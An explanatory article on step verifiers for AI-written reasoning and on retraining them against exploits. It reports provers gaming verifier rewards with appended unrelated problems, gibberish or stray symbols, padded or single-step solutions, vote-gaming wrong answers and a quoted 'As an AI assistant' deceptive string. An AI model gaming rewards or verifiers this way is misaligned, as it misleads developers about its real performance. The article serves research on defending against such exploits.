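# Retraining step verifiers on the invalid steps that fooled them

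## What is a step verifier, and how is it retrained on its own failures?

A step verifier is a machine-learning model that reads a written argument one inference at a time and judges whether each follows from what came before. Developers use step verifiers to check arguments that language models, called provers, write in ordinary prose, where one mistake can undermine everything after it. When the verifier accepts an invalid step, developers can label that step as invalid, add it to the verifier's training data and retrain the verifier. The prover then searches for invalid steps that the new version accepts, and the cycle repeats.

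A proof written in a formal language needs no trained verifier, because a computer program can check each line against fixed rules. Most reasoning has no such language ready for it, and Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that even translating an informal problem into formal terms can be difficult. A verifier for such reasoning has to learn from examples.

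### Arguments written as steps

A step consists of premises and one conclusion. A conclusion that serves as a premise of a later step is an intermediate conclusion. The whole argument forms a tree, with the known facts as leaves, the intermediate conclusions as branching points, and the statement to be proved as the root. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first dataset of such trees. It contains 1,840 trees with 5,881 steps in total, and each tree explains the answer to a school science question.

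One tree that their model generated explains why cheese will not melt in a fridge. In paraphrase, it runs:

- Things put in a cold place stay cold, and a refrigerator is for cooling things. So things put in a refrigerator stay cold.
- The cheese is in the refrigerator. So the cheese stays cold.
- Cold objects do not melt in the cold. So the cheese will not melt.

The opening step does not strictly follow from its premises, because neither states that a refrigerator is a cold place. But the dataset's annotators counted a step as valid if its conclusion was one "a person would typically infer" from the premises, so the line between valid and invalid depends on human judgement.

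The same model also produced steps that were clearly invalid. Asked whether a person can see someone in a dark room, it combined the premises that one person is in the dark room and that another is looking into it, and concluded that the person outside can see the person inside. Dalvi and colleagues read 100 steps from imperfect trees and judged 30% of them correct. In 47% of the faulty steps, the conclusion did not follow from the premises, because the model had used a fact that appeared elsewhere in its input but was missing from the step.

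### How a verifier scores a step

One kind of step verifier is an entailment classifier, a model trained to say whether one text follows from another. Researchers call this task natural language inference. Yang, Deng and Chen (2022), in *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search*, took an existing language model and trained it further on steps with the labels "valid" and "invalid". The premises go in, in random order, followed by the conclusion, and a score between 0 and 1 comes out. The facts given at the start all score 1, and each conclusion scores as low as the weakest thing it depends on:

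score of a conclusion = min(score of its step, scores of its premises)

If the three steps about the cheese scored 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, the argument would score 0.40. Yang and colleagues used these scores to search for the best proof. On the entailment-tree dataset, the share of fully correct proofs rose from the previous best of 27.7% to 33.3% when irrelevant facts were mixed in with the useful ones.

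A process reward model does similar work, mostly on mathematical reasoning. It reads the problem and all the earlier steps along with the new one, and its scores help choose between finished solutions, steer the search for a solution or train the prover. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) describes such a verifier as a function that takes a problem and a sequence of steps and returns yes or no for the last step, assuming the earlier ones are correct. To check a whole argument, it is run on the first step, then on the first two, and so on. The argument passes if every answer is yes, and otherwise the first no marks the first error.

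Whether a step is valid is separate from whether its conclusion is true. In "Paris is in France; France is in Europe; so bees make honey", the conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, so the step is invalid. *Entailer* (2022) therefore uses two scores, one for whether a statement is true and one for whether the premises entail it.

A verifier that answers yes or no can go wrong in two ways:

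| | The verifier accepts | The verifier rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **The step is valid** | Correct | False rejection (a completeness error) |
| **The step is invalid** | False acceptance (a soundness error) | Correct |

Soundness means never accepting an invalid step, though for a trained model people usually settle for rarely accepting one under a stated attack. Completeness means accepting valid steps. A verifier that rejects every step it is slightly unsure of will make fewer false acceptances but more false rejections. After a false rejection the prover can try again, as Balcan and colleagues note in their 2026 paper, whereas after a false acceptance it builds on the error.

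Retrying can also defeat a verifier, as the same group's 2025 paper describes. A verifier with a low error rate on a random sample of arguments may still be insecure, because a prover told that step four is wrong can keep replacing that step until a replacement passes. If each invalid attempt had an independent 1% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts got through would be about 63%. The real chance could well be higher, since the replacement steps may be unlike anything in the verifier's training data.

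### Shortcuts

A well-trained classifier can accept an invalid step in large part because of its training data. Training rewards any pattern that predicts the labels, even one unrelated to inference.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues tested two large entailment datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI. For each premise, paid workers had written one conclusion that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The researchers trained a simple text classifier that was given only the conclusions. It picked the right label for 67% of SNLI and about 53% of MultiNLI, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label. Workers had tended to use words such as "nobody" and "never" in false conclusions, and had replaced "dog" with "animal" to write true ones.

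Another shortcut is word overlap, which means accepting any conclusion whose words all appear in the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that classifiers do this. In MultiNLI's training set they counted 2,158 examples that fit the rule and 261 that break it. They wrote test sentences on which the rule fails, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor", from which it does not follow that the doctor paid the actor. Four classifiers that did well on the ordinary test scored below 10% in most of these cases, where guessing at random would score 50%. One of them, BERT, then a leading language model, got none of the examples right in which the subject and object had swapped places.

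These classifiers are old, but the problem persists in newer data and current models. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a conclusion-only classifier also does well on entailment examples written by language models. In *SEA-NLI* (2026), which covers Southeast Asian culture, guessing the label from word overlap was right 57% of the time before the researchers filtered their examples and 40% of the time on their hard set. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) found the same shortcut pattern in all eight large language models it tested, on items they had not seen before.

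Large language models also tend to mistake plausible conclusions for valid inferences. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) measured this on syllogisms (arguments with two premises and a conclusion). On a measure of bias where zero means that plausibility has no influence, the model Qwen3-14B scored 0.213 when it answered immediately and 0.014 when it reasoned in writing first. A verifier that reasons before it answers is probably much harder to mislead in this way. However, the syllogisms were a fixed test, and a prover that searches for the verifier's weak spots is a harder one.

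### An example over two rounds

Suppose that a prover is arguing about the objects in a box, and writes this step:

> Everything metal in the box conducts electricity. The spoon in the box conducts electricity. So the spoon is metal.

The step is invalid. All the metal objects conduct, but other objects may too. If the spoon were carbon fibre, both premises would be true and the conclusion false. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent. The verifier accepts the step. The conclusion reuses words from the premises and most spoons that conduct are metal, which are features that can mislead a classifier.

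The developers label the step invalid, collect a few hundred more like it about keys, coins and wires, and retrain. The new verifier rejects the spoon step, and it rejects versions about objects that were not in the new data. The prover's old move has stopped working, so it tries variations until one passes:

> Everything metal in the box conducts electricity. The spoon is in the box. So the spoon conducts electricity.

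This is a different fallacy. The rule covers only metal objects, but the step drops that condition, so a wooden spoon is a counterexample. None of the steps added in the first round had this form.

What did the verifier learn in the first round? It may have learned that a rule cannot be run backwards, in which case the repair also covers arguments about birds or medicines. Or it may have learned to distrust any conclusion of the form "so this object is metal". A valid step can tell the developers which:

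> Everything in the box that conducts electricity is metal. The spoon in the box conducts electricity. So the spoon is metal.

A verifier that follows the direction of the rule accepts this step, but one with the cruder habit rejects it. In that case, the first repair has reduced false acceptances but introduced new false rejections.

### The loop

Any kind of invalid step that the verifier accepts, and that a prover can produce again and again, is an exploit. Whoever searches for exploits is an attacker. It can be the prover itself, another model or a group of people. With these terms the general procedure is:

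1. **Train** a verifier on steps with labels, some valid and some invalid.
2. **Attack** it. The attacker writes steps, submits them and keeps the ones the verifier accepts.
3. **Label** the accepted steps. Someone or something other than the verifier decides which of them are really invalid.
4. **Add** the false acceptances to the training data, along with valid steps that resemble them.
5. **Retrain** the verifier on the enlarged data.
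6. **Attack again**, going back to step 2 with the new verifier, until the attacker finds nothing within its budget or the developers run out of theirs.

One pass through steps 2 to 5 is a round.

The valid steps in item 4 are easy to leave out because the attack finds only steps that the verifier wrongly accepted, all of which are labeled "invalid". A verifier trained on these alone can eliminate its training errors by rejecting every step, and nothing in the data discourages this. A verifier that rejects everything is sound but useless, so Balcan and colleagues, in the 2025 paper, also require a sound verifier to accept at least some correct reasoning.

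In practice developers keep the original training data, so the damage is more likely to be limited to certain kinds of input. McCoy and colleagues, for example, retrained BERT on MultiNLI plus a large batch of sentences like those in their test, but left out certain types to see whether the improvement would carry over to them. The added sentences included invalid passives but no valid ones, such as "The lawyer was advised by the actor, so the actor advised the lawyer". BERT then got 0% of the valid passives right, and the researchers thought it had probably learned that a passive premise always means "does not follow".

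Deleting the troublesome examples does not help much either. Gururangan and colleagues observed that if one removes every contradiction containing the word "no", the word then appears mostly under the other labels and becomes a new clue. They recommended balancing such clues across the labels. In the spoon example, that means pairing each invalid step with a valid one that has the same objects and almost the same words. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran three rounds with paid people as the attackers. They asked for examples under every label and kept in the training set the examples that the model had judged correctly.

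### Where the rounds can lead

The exploits may run out if a modest number of fallacies and shortcuts account for most of the invalid steps the verifier accepts, and if each repair removes a whole kind of error. Attackers would then need more and more attempts to find an exploit, and eventually would find none.

Alternatively, each repair may leave other exploits open. The prover stops applying rules backwards and starts dropping conditions. When the developers repair that, it starts inferring "all" from "most". The verifier improves on every fallacy in its training data, yet a new attacker succeeds about as often in the tenth round as in the first.

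During the retraining loop these can look the same for a while, because in both cases the prover's most-used exploit stops working after retraining. A better test uses a new attacker, trained or recruited after the last retraining and given the same number of attempts in every round. The number of invalid steps the verifier accepts is a poor guide, because anyone can make endless copies of the spoon step by changing the spoon. The important number is how many kinds of error the verifier has to learn separately.

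The retraining experiment by McCoy and colleagues gives a little support to each possibility. BERT did well on some sentence types that the researchers withheld from retraining, including those that open with an adverb such as "certainly" or "probably". It also improved on another team's sentences about comparisons, greatly on short ones and modestly on long ones. It failed completely on valid passives. But the researchers had fixed their test sentences in advance, and nobody searched for errors the retrained model would still accept.

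## How does a prover come to write invalid steps that the verifier accepts?

Language models make mistakes even when nothing rewards them, so a prover will write some invalid steps, and the verifier will accept some of those by chance. These mistakes become exploits when a process favours text that the verifier scores highly, such as a program that picks the highest-scoring of many answers, or an algorithm that trains the prover to write more of what the verifier accepted. Developers can also use these processes deliberately, to find exploits before anyone relies on the verifier.

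### Sampling many answers

The easiest way to find invalid steps that the verifier accepts is to have the prover answer each problem many times and compare the final answers with a key. A solution that ends in a wrong answer must contain at least one invalid step. If a process reward model gives every step of that solution a high score, it has wrongly accepted at least one of them, though a person still has to read the solution to find where.

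PRM800K, a public collection of 800,000 human judgements on the steps of mathematical solutions, was built this way in 2023. Such judgements are expensive, and these cover only 12,000 problems (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025, *ScalePRM*). Many wrong solutions contain errors that the reward model already recognises, and labels for those teach it little. Annotators therefore judged solutions that the current model scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The model was retrained several times during the collection, so that later batches came from errors the newer versions still missed.

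The team called this active learning and found that it made the labels considerably more useful. When the finished reward model chose among many solutions to each problem, its choice was correct for 78% of a sample of competition problems. But the prover never adapted to the verifier, so the result is little evidence of how the verifier would cope with a prover that did.

Looking for wrong final answers also misses invalid solutions that reach the correct answer. A prover can guess an answer, check that it fits, and present the result as a derivation. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of how language models answer frontier science questions, offers the untested hypothesis that training on final answers encourages this, since a correct answer earns the same reward whether the model guessed or derived it.

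Choosing solutions by verifier score can turn up invalid ones that the verifier accepts, even when nobody is looking for them. In best-of-n selection, the prover writes n solutions and the user gets the one that the verifier scores highest. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of valid solutions and 2% of invalid ones. On a problem that the prover solves half the time, about 2% of the accepted solutions are invalid. On a problem that it solves once in a thousand tries, about 96% are. The verifier's acceptances are therefore least reliable on hard problems, where people most want its help.

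Something similar happens in tests of AI agents. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks on a simulated smartphone, and even the best one succeeded only 42% of the time. The paper also checked two verifiers on 450 runs that people had labelled. When a language model judged the runs unaided, nearly half of those it accepted had failed.

Sampling can only find exploits that the prover already writes occasionally. If an exploit appears in one solution in a million, best-of-100 selection will almost never find it.

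### Training on the verifier's score

Reinforcement learning removes that limit. The prover writes several solutions to a problem, the verifier scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the prover to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. The adjusted prover then writes the next solutions, so an exploit that began as a rare accident can become common.

The arithmetic favours rare accidents. Rahman and colleagues gave the prover 16 attempts at each problem and computed, for each attempt,

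advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. If the verifier accepts eight of 16 attempts at a problem, each accepted attempt gets an advantage of about 1. If it accepts only one, that attempt gets nearly 4. Lone acceptances tend to come from hard problems, where most acceptances are false. If the verifier rejects all 16, the prover learns nothing from the problem, so an exploit has to occur by chance once before training can amplify it.

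*VeriGate* (2026) warns in general terms that process reward models learn from imperfect labels, and that a prover trained directly on their scores can exploit their systematic flaws. Two groups have documented cases of this in which nobody asked the prover to deceive.

Rahman and colleagues trained verifiers on labels from another model, then kept the verifiers fixed while training a smaller prover on 17,000 mathematics problems. One verifier gave only a verdict on the whole solution, another judged each step first, and a third also wrote out its reasons. The prover received a reward of 1 if the verdict was yes.

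When nothing restricted the layout of a solution, the prover learned to follow a failed attempt at the problem with an unrelated problem that it could solve. One question asked how many minutes a walk would take, including a stop at a coffee shop. The prover answered 2.5, its figure for the walking speed, when the correct answer was 204. It then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −½, twice. The verifier gave this solution the full reward.

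Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, studied a narrower kind of verifier, which compares the prover's final answer with the answer key. It does not judge steps, but it is also a trained model whose acceptance earns the reward. Fixed rules rejected about 14% of correct answers, for example by failing to match 45° with π/4, so the researchers added a language model to recheck the answers that the rules rejected. They also fine-tuned a small model to do this on about 20,000 examples. On an ordinary test, fine-tuning raised the share of its acceptances that were right from 0.68 to 0.73, and the share of correct answers that it accepted from 0.49 to 0.62.

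The fine-tuned verifier was a worse source of reward than the original small model. The prover's best average score across six benchmarks was 57.3% with the original model, 55.6% with the fine-tuned one and 55.0% with rules alone. At each training checkpoint, the researchers sampled 1,000 problems and also had the answers graded by GPT-4o, a larger model whose marks agreed closely with human ones. The fine-tuned verifier's rewards eventually diverged from GPT-4o's.

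The prover fooled the verifier in two ways, by submitting a single character such as "{" or a long string of gibberish. In one case the correct answer was 0.3. The verifier's written reasoning described the submission as a set containing only 0.3 and concluded that this set was equivalent to the number, in effect taking the missing value from the answer key. In another case the verifier copied out a line of random characters and then declared it equal to 2,039,191.

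| Verifier that supplied the reward | What the reward did | What independent measures did |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues: judges each step, no layout rules | Reached the maximum of 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps | Accuracy on competition mathematics fell to near zero |
| Rahman and colleagues: verdict only, no layout rules | Progressed smoothly until about step 400, then the run collapsed | Accuracy fell to near zero |
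| Huang and colleagues: fine-tuned verifier, mathematics | Surged at about step 450 | GPT-4o's marks fell steeply towards the end |
| Huang and colleagues: fine-tuned verifier, general science | Pulled away from GPT-4o's marks after about step 200, by up to roughly 0.2 | Accuracy on graduate-level science questions was 35.9%, against 36.4% before training |
| Huang and colleagues: a verifier that outputs a verdict with no reasoning, mathematics | Rose from 0.43 at step 50 to 0.56 at step 550 | GPT-4o's marks stayed within 0.004, and accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 6.9% to 21.7% |

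The last verifier in the table did not collapse during the run. Huang and colleagues think that a verifier that writes out its reasoning gives the prover more to attack, because a misleading phrase in the answer can steer the reasoning. Rahman and colleagues' experiments loosely fit this, since their verdict-only verifier lasted several times longer than the others. But it did collapse, so leaving out the reasoning may only delay the collapse.

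Once Rahman and colleagues required a single answer with nothing after it, the appended problems no longer earned reward and training went well. The verifier that wrote out its reasons then produced the best prover, which scored 41% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with about 34% for provers trained with either of the other verifiers. Over six benchmarks, the prover improved from 34.5% to 47.4%, more than the 43.9% it reached when the reward came from the answer key. So training against a fixed verifier does not have to end in exploitation, at least within one run of ordinary length.

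Neither group could have predicted these results from ordinary accuracy tests. On a benchmark for finding mistakes in mathematical solutions, the verifier that wrote reasons scored slightly lower than the one that only judged steps (65.7 against 67.5), yet training with it produced a much better prover. In the other study, the fine-tuned verifier was more accurate than the original but easier to fool.

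### Exploiting the scoring formula

The rewards so far came from a single verdict. Developers often want the judgements on individual steps to count too, and the way they combine them creates openings of its own. Rahman and colleagues tried this formula:

reward = 0.4 × (share of steps judged correct) + 0.6 × (verdict on the whole solution)

A five-step solution with two steps judged wrong and a negative verdict earns a reward of 0.24. Adding fifteen trivially true steps raises the reward to 0.36. In training, the reward and the number of steps rose together. At training step 80, the prover solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps. By training step 270, it was taking 39, with separate lines stating that each of two notations represents a number.

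Both solutions reached the right answer, 70, but the longer one contains an invalid step. It lists the divisors of 56 greater than 16 as 14, 28 and 56. A later line discards the 14, so the error doesn't affect the answer here, but a longer solution has more places for such errors.

Another formula rewarded each correct step with 1 divided by the number of steps. Under that rule the prover put its entire solution into one step, which earned the full 1 if the verifier approved it. The verifier still tried to split the step into parts, but it usually marked the opening part correct. That was enough to earn the credit, so errors further down did little to reduce this part of the reward.

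In a third scheme, the algorithm ignored the verifier's judgement of a step when it conflicted with the verdict on the whole solution. The solutions again kept getting longer. The researchers report that the verifier struggled to assess very long solutions and marked few of their steps as wrong. The padding seems to have led the verifier to accept invalid steps, as well as raising an average.

### Which exploits can retraining remove?

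Developers could label all of these outputs and add them to the training data, as the loop requires, but in several cases this would be the wrong fix.

Padding is the clearest example. Most of the added steps are valid, so the verifier is right to accept them, and labelling them "invalid" to discourage padding would teach it to reject true statements. The fault is in the formula, and a penalty on the number of steps addresses it directly. Similarly, merging everything into one step should be fixed in the program that divides a solution into steps.

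When a prover appends a different problem to its solution, retraining the verifier might work, but a rule is better. The arithmetic in the appended part can be correct, but the verifier is judging the answer to the wrong question. Developers could add thousands of such solutions to the training data, labeled "invalid", and hope that the verifier learns to check which question the solution answers. A program that requires exactly one answer, with nothing after it, catches every instance of the trick, and the next round of retraining can't change it.

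Either a short program or retraining could work against gibberish and stray symbols. The program can reject most strings that are not answers, but the evidence on training is mixed. Huang and colleagues wrote thirteen kinds of deceptive answer for 471 problems, including symbols, random characters and sentences such as "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct", and measured how often each verifier accepted them. Fine-tuning cut the acceptance rate for gibberish from 20.8% to 10.6%, but raised it from 21.7% to 35.0% for the assistant-style sentences and from 23.6% to 29.5% for stray symbols. The fine-tuning examples were ordinary model answers, none of them written to deceive, so the results do not show what retraining on deceptive answers would do.

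That leaves invalid inferences that read well, like the argument in the previous section that a spoon must be metal because it conducts electricity. No simple program can recognise these. The developers need labels and a verifier that generalises from them, so this is the kind of exploit that justifies the retraining loop.

The best evidence that provers find such exploits comes from *Reward Under Attack* (2026), which tested process reward models. Provers trained on the reward model's feedback alone reached near-perfect scores while their real accuracy stagnated. The paper attributes 43% of the gain in reward to style. One reward model encouraged elaborate but flawed reasoning, and another, from the Qwen family, encouraged minimal text with too little substance to contain mistakes.

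The second of these styles, writing only safe platitudes, is hard to use for retraining because there may be no invalid step to label, only a failure to make progress. Flawed but elaborate reasoning is more useful, as long as the new data also includes valid steps in the same style.

Why are so many of the reported exploits about format? I suspect the answer is mostly reach.

Appending an easy problem works on every question in the training set, so every question reinforces it. A bad inference about spoons works only if it fits the problem and the problem involves something like a spoon. Reinforcement learning will therefore tend to find the general tricks first. If developers start the retraining loop without rules that block these tricks, they can expect the first rounds to fill with gibberish and appended matrix exercises, and they will probably learn little about how well the verifier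 judges inferences.

### Should the prover being checked also be the attacker?

In all of these cases, the exploits came from the model that the verifier was supposed to check. This helps because the verifier will be checking that model's output. If the prover often drops the condition from a rule and never runs a rule backwards, examples of dropped conditions are more useful than a textbook list of fallacies. The frequency of each error also gives some idea of which repair matters most. Collecting the examples takes little extra work, since training the prover produces them anyway.

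The drawback is that a prover finds only the weaknesses its current training leads it to. With the same verifier, Rahman and colleagues got padding from one formula and single-step solutions from another, so a developer who tried only one formula would have seen only one weakness. The length of training also matters. Their verdict-only verifier showed no sign of trouble for about 400 training steps, so anyone who stopped at step 300 could have concluded that it was safe.

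Huang and colleagues found a weakness in a verifier that their prover never exploited. The original small model, before fine-tuning, accepted stray symbols 23.6% of the time and gibberish 20.8% of the time, but the prover trained against it used neither. They suggest that their prover was not strong enough to exploit the weakness, in which case a stronger one might. The verifier's instructions are another possible explanation. In the ordinary accuracy tests, the original model was instructed to reject nonsense such as a random string, but the fine-tuned model was not. If the original model had the same instructions during training, they may have helped prevent the exploit. Either way, the fact that one prover did not use an exploit was poor evidence that the verifier could resist it.

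Heavier search also weakens the argument that the prover's errors are the relevant ones. An unchanged prover makes the mistakes its users will encounter, but it explores little. A prover trained against the verifier for long enough explores a great deal, but by then it may solve almost no problems and write in a way no user would see. It also tends to repeat one trick that works, so thousands of false acceptances may all be the same kind of error. Saving its output at many points during training, before it starts repeating itself, would give more variety than taking it all from the end.

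A separate model, rather than the prover in use, can attack the verifier. It can be a "sneaky" prover, which is rewarded for wrong solutions that convince the verifier, or a generator that corrupts correct steps. Such attackers look for errors that the ordinary prover has no incentive to explore, but some of the labels may then go to errors it would never make.

Developers would have to repeat the search when the prover improves, whichever model does the attacking. The provers in these two studies had about seven billion parameters, and a larger one might not find the same tricks. Neither group retrained a verifier on the exploits its prover had found. Rahman and colleagues list training the verifier alongside the prover as future work.

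## Who establishes that an accepted step is invalid?

Before developers can retrain a verifier on the invalid steps it accepted, someone has to identify them among all the steps it accepted. The verifier cannot do this, because it scored all of those steps as valid. The judge needs an advantage over the verifier, such as an answer key, expert knowledge, a formal proof checker or many more attempts at the same step.

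### How accurate does the judge have to be?

Most of the steps that a decent verifier accepts are valid, so even rare mistakes by the judge matter. Suppose the verifier accepts 1,000 steps, of which 10 are invalid, and the judge errs 2% of the time in either direction. On average, the judge flags 9.8 of the invalid steps and 19.8 of the 990 valid ones. About two thirds of the flagged steps are therefore valid, and retraining on them would teach the verifier to reject good reasoning.

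If p is the share of accepted steps that are invalid and e is the judge's error rate, then

mislabelled share = e(1 − p) ÷ [e(1 − p) + (1 − e)p]

The result is one half when p equals e, so most of the judge's flags are wrong once invalid steps are rarer than its own mistakes. Every successful round lowers p and leaves e where it was. The labels therefore get worse as the verifier gets better:

| Invalid steps per 1,000 accepted | Invalid steps flagged | Valid steps flagged | Share of flags that are wrong | Same share if a second judge must agree |
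|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98 | 18 | 16% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 9.8 | 19.8 | 67% | 4% |
| 1 | 0.98 | 19.98 | 95% | 29% |

The last column assumes that the second judge is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently. The second judge adds little work because it only checks the 30 or so flagged steps. It discards some real errors, leaving 9.6 of the 10. A majority vote of three judges keeps almost all 10 real errors, but about 10% of the steps it flags are valid.

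The assumption that judges err independently is a strong one. Suppose one valid step in a hundred looks wrong to every judge, perhaps because its conclusion is surprising. Then 9.9 of the 990 valid steps, about as many as there are real errors, would be judged invalid however many judges vote.

Developers can also raise p by sampling steps from solutions with wrong final answers. A five-step solution with a wrong final answer contains at least one invalid step, so 1,000 steps from such solutions include at least 200 invalid ones. If exactly 200 are invalid, the same judge would flag 196 of them along with 16 of the 800 valid steps, and about 8% of its flags would be wrong. PRM800K's annotators worked on solutions with wrong final answers, which by this arithmetic should have made their "invalid" labels more reliable, as well as making their labels more informative.

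### What an answer key misses

Answer keys don't catch faulty reasoning that reaches the correct answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is in 237 solutions by three frontier models to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. The team labelled the answer and the reasoning separately, and of the 107 solutions with an error in the reasoning, 24 reached the correct answer. The keys were also unreliable. Of the 99 questions the team reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible.

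Flawed reasoning can reach the right answer in several ways. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a model that writes a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and then states the correct answer, x = 73, on the next line. A model may also find some of a problem's solutions without proving there are no others. In the olympiad solutions that people annotated for *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), logical fallacies and guessing made up most of the errors.

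Yeadon and colleagues tested whether eight language models judge the steps of a solution better when they can see the correct answer. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed solutions that a judge flags and the share of sound ones that it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. Seeing the answer raised the models' average score from 0.637 to 0.796. They caught 30 percentage points more of the flawed solutions with wrong answers, but 8 points fewer of those with right answers and wrong reasoning, a drop small enough to be chance.

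The team then gave seven of the models false answer keys. When the key matched a solution's wrong answer, the models flagged the solution 66 points less often, and less often than when they had no key. When the key contradicted a sound solution, they flagged it 58 points more often. In 83% of these newly flagged cases, they blamed a specific valid step in the middle of the reasoning. In a retraining loop, each of those steps would be wrongly labeled "invalid".

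Rahman and colleagues found a milder version of this in their training data. Verifiers trained on labels from a model that had seen the answer key scored 66.4 on a benchmark for locating errors, compared with 67.5 for those trained on the best labels made without a key. They attribute the gap to anchoring, in which the model with the key approved flawed steps in solutions that reached the correct answer and rejected sound steps in solutions that did not.

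Outside mathematics and science, there is usually no answer key to show the judge. For example, nobody can look up whether a contract was breached, so whoever judges an argument about it has to assess its inferences directly.

### Where people disagree

Experts can establish that a step is invalid, but they often disagree about where an argument fails. In a pilot for the physics study, six annotators read the same 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% of the time on whether the reasoning contained an error, but only 43% of the time on which step was the first false one. In the main study, Yeadon and colleagues compared physicists' labels with those from a structured debate between two language models. The labels agreed on whether there was an error for 79% of solutions. When both identified a step, the steps matched 51% of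 the time, compared with 15% expected by chance.

Some of this disagreement was about rules. In the pilot, the annotators argued most about exploratory reasoning, where a model tries an approach and then abandons it. The team decided to count false claims made along the way as errors, but not the abandonment itself. The lead author settled the remaining disputes without seeing which source had proposed each label. These included 16 of the 24 solutions with a right answer and flawed reasoning, so one person often decided the label in the hardest cases.

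Entailment also raises the question of what counts as a premise. Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, checked 386 human-written derivations from P-FOLIO, a dataset of logic problems. Each step cites the premises or earlier steps it depends on. A language model translated each conclusion into formal logic, and Z3, an automated solver, checked whether it followed from what the writer had cited. Only 52% of the derivations passed.

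Of the 230 steps that failed, 191 did follow once the solver could use all the premises of the problem. The writers had reasoned correctly but had not cited every premise they needed. Such a step is invalid if it must follow strictly from the cited premises, but valid if it can rely on the whole problem. Two competent annotators could therefore give it opposite labels, and a verifier trained on both would learn a mixture of two standards. Developers have to choose one standard before the first round. Dalvi and colleagues' rule for their entailment trees, which accepted what a person would typically infer, is looser than either.

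Ansari and Liza read the other 39 failures, all steps that the solver had rejected twice, and found 21 real reasoning errors, 11 faulty translations and 7 mistakes in the dataset's own annotations. Nearly half were therefore not reasoning errors. Among 50 steps that had passed, they also found four in which the formula did not faithfully represent the sentence. The solver follows its rules perfectly, but it checks only the formula, which a language model wrote. The method also needs premises already in formal logic. P-FOLIO supplies these, but most arguments are not written that way.

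Cheaper annotators may miss the errors. For *FindTheFlaws* (2025), experts checked and edited deliberately flawed solutions to science questions. They were told to make the errors subtle enough to convince even non-experts with time to search the internet and use a calculator. A prover trained against a verifier could learn to write such steps without being told to. People who try to fool a verifier can also be wrong about their own examples, so studies such as the one by Nie and colleagues have other people check the examples that fooled the model.

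*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) judges each step by comparing it automatically with a reference solution, without using people or a language model as the judge. The comparison covers features such as wording, names, numbers and the order of operations. Such a comparison can reject a valid step that takes a different route, and it may accept an invalid step that stays close to the reference.

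### Asking the same model sixteen times

If no better judge is available, developers can have a model check each step many times and take the majority verdict. Rahman and colleagues built their training labels this way, without an answer key. They had a model with 32 billion parameters check eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems, 16 times per solution, and took the majority verdict on each step. For each solution, they kept one written check that matched the majority at every step as the training example.

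To test the labels, the researchers annotated 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's verdicts. A single check agreed with their annotations on 76% of steps, and the majority verdict on 89%.

The procedure also worked when the judge was no stronger than the verifier. The researchers repeated it using the same 14-billion-parameter model as the judge and then as the verifier to be trained. Without training, that model scored 52.2 on the error-locating benchmark. Training on its own single checks raised the score to 61.8, and training on its majority verdicts raised it to 65.1. Some of the gain may come from practice with the task format, but the result suggests that a model can learn from its own judgements that took more computation.

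An 11% error rate would still be far too high for the later rounds of a loop. If 10 of 1,000 accepted steps were invalid, a judge with that rate would flag about 9 of them along with 109 valid steps, so 92% of its flags would be wrong. The real error rate could be lower or higher, since some of the disagreements may be the annotators' mistakes and accepted steps are not a random sample. Voting worked for Rahman and colleagues partly because they were labelling ordinary solutions, in which errors are much more common.

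Votes also lose their value if training can change them. Rahman and colleagues replaced the answer key with the most common answer among the prover's own 16 solutions. The prover trained normally for about 150 steps, then learned to give the same wrong answer 16 times, which earned the maximum reward.

### DeepSeekMath-V2

Proofs are hard to label because many have no final answer to compare with a key. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a DeepSeek model that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose and also checks them. The paper presents a working version of the retraining loop, although its verifier scores a whole proof and lists its faults instead of judging each step.

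The first labels came from people. The team collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a proof with minor errors or missing details 0.5, and a proof with a fatal flaw 0. The verifier then trained by reinforcement learning. It wrote an analysis and a score for each proof, and as long as the output had the right format it received

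reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

Under this formula, a verifier that correctly scores a bad proof 0 gets the full reward even if the faults it lists do not exist. The mathematicians therefore scored the analyses too, and the team used those scores to train a meta-verifier, a model that judges whether the claimed faults are real and justify the score. After the meta-verifier's mark was added as a factor in the reward, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier also produced these quality figures, so some of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write what the meta-verifier rewards rather than from better analysis.

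As the problems became harder and the errors subtler, labelling by hand took longer and longer. The team replaced it with this procedure:

1. The verifier analyses a proof n times, independently.
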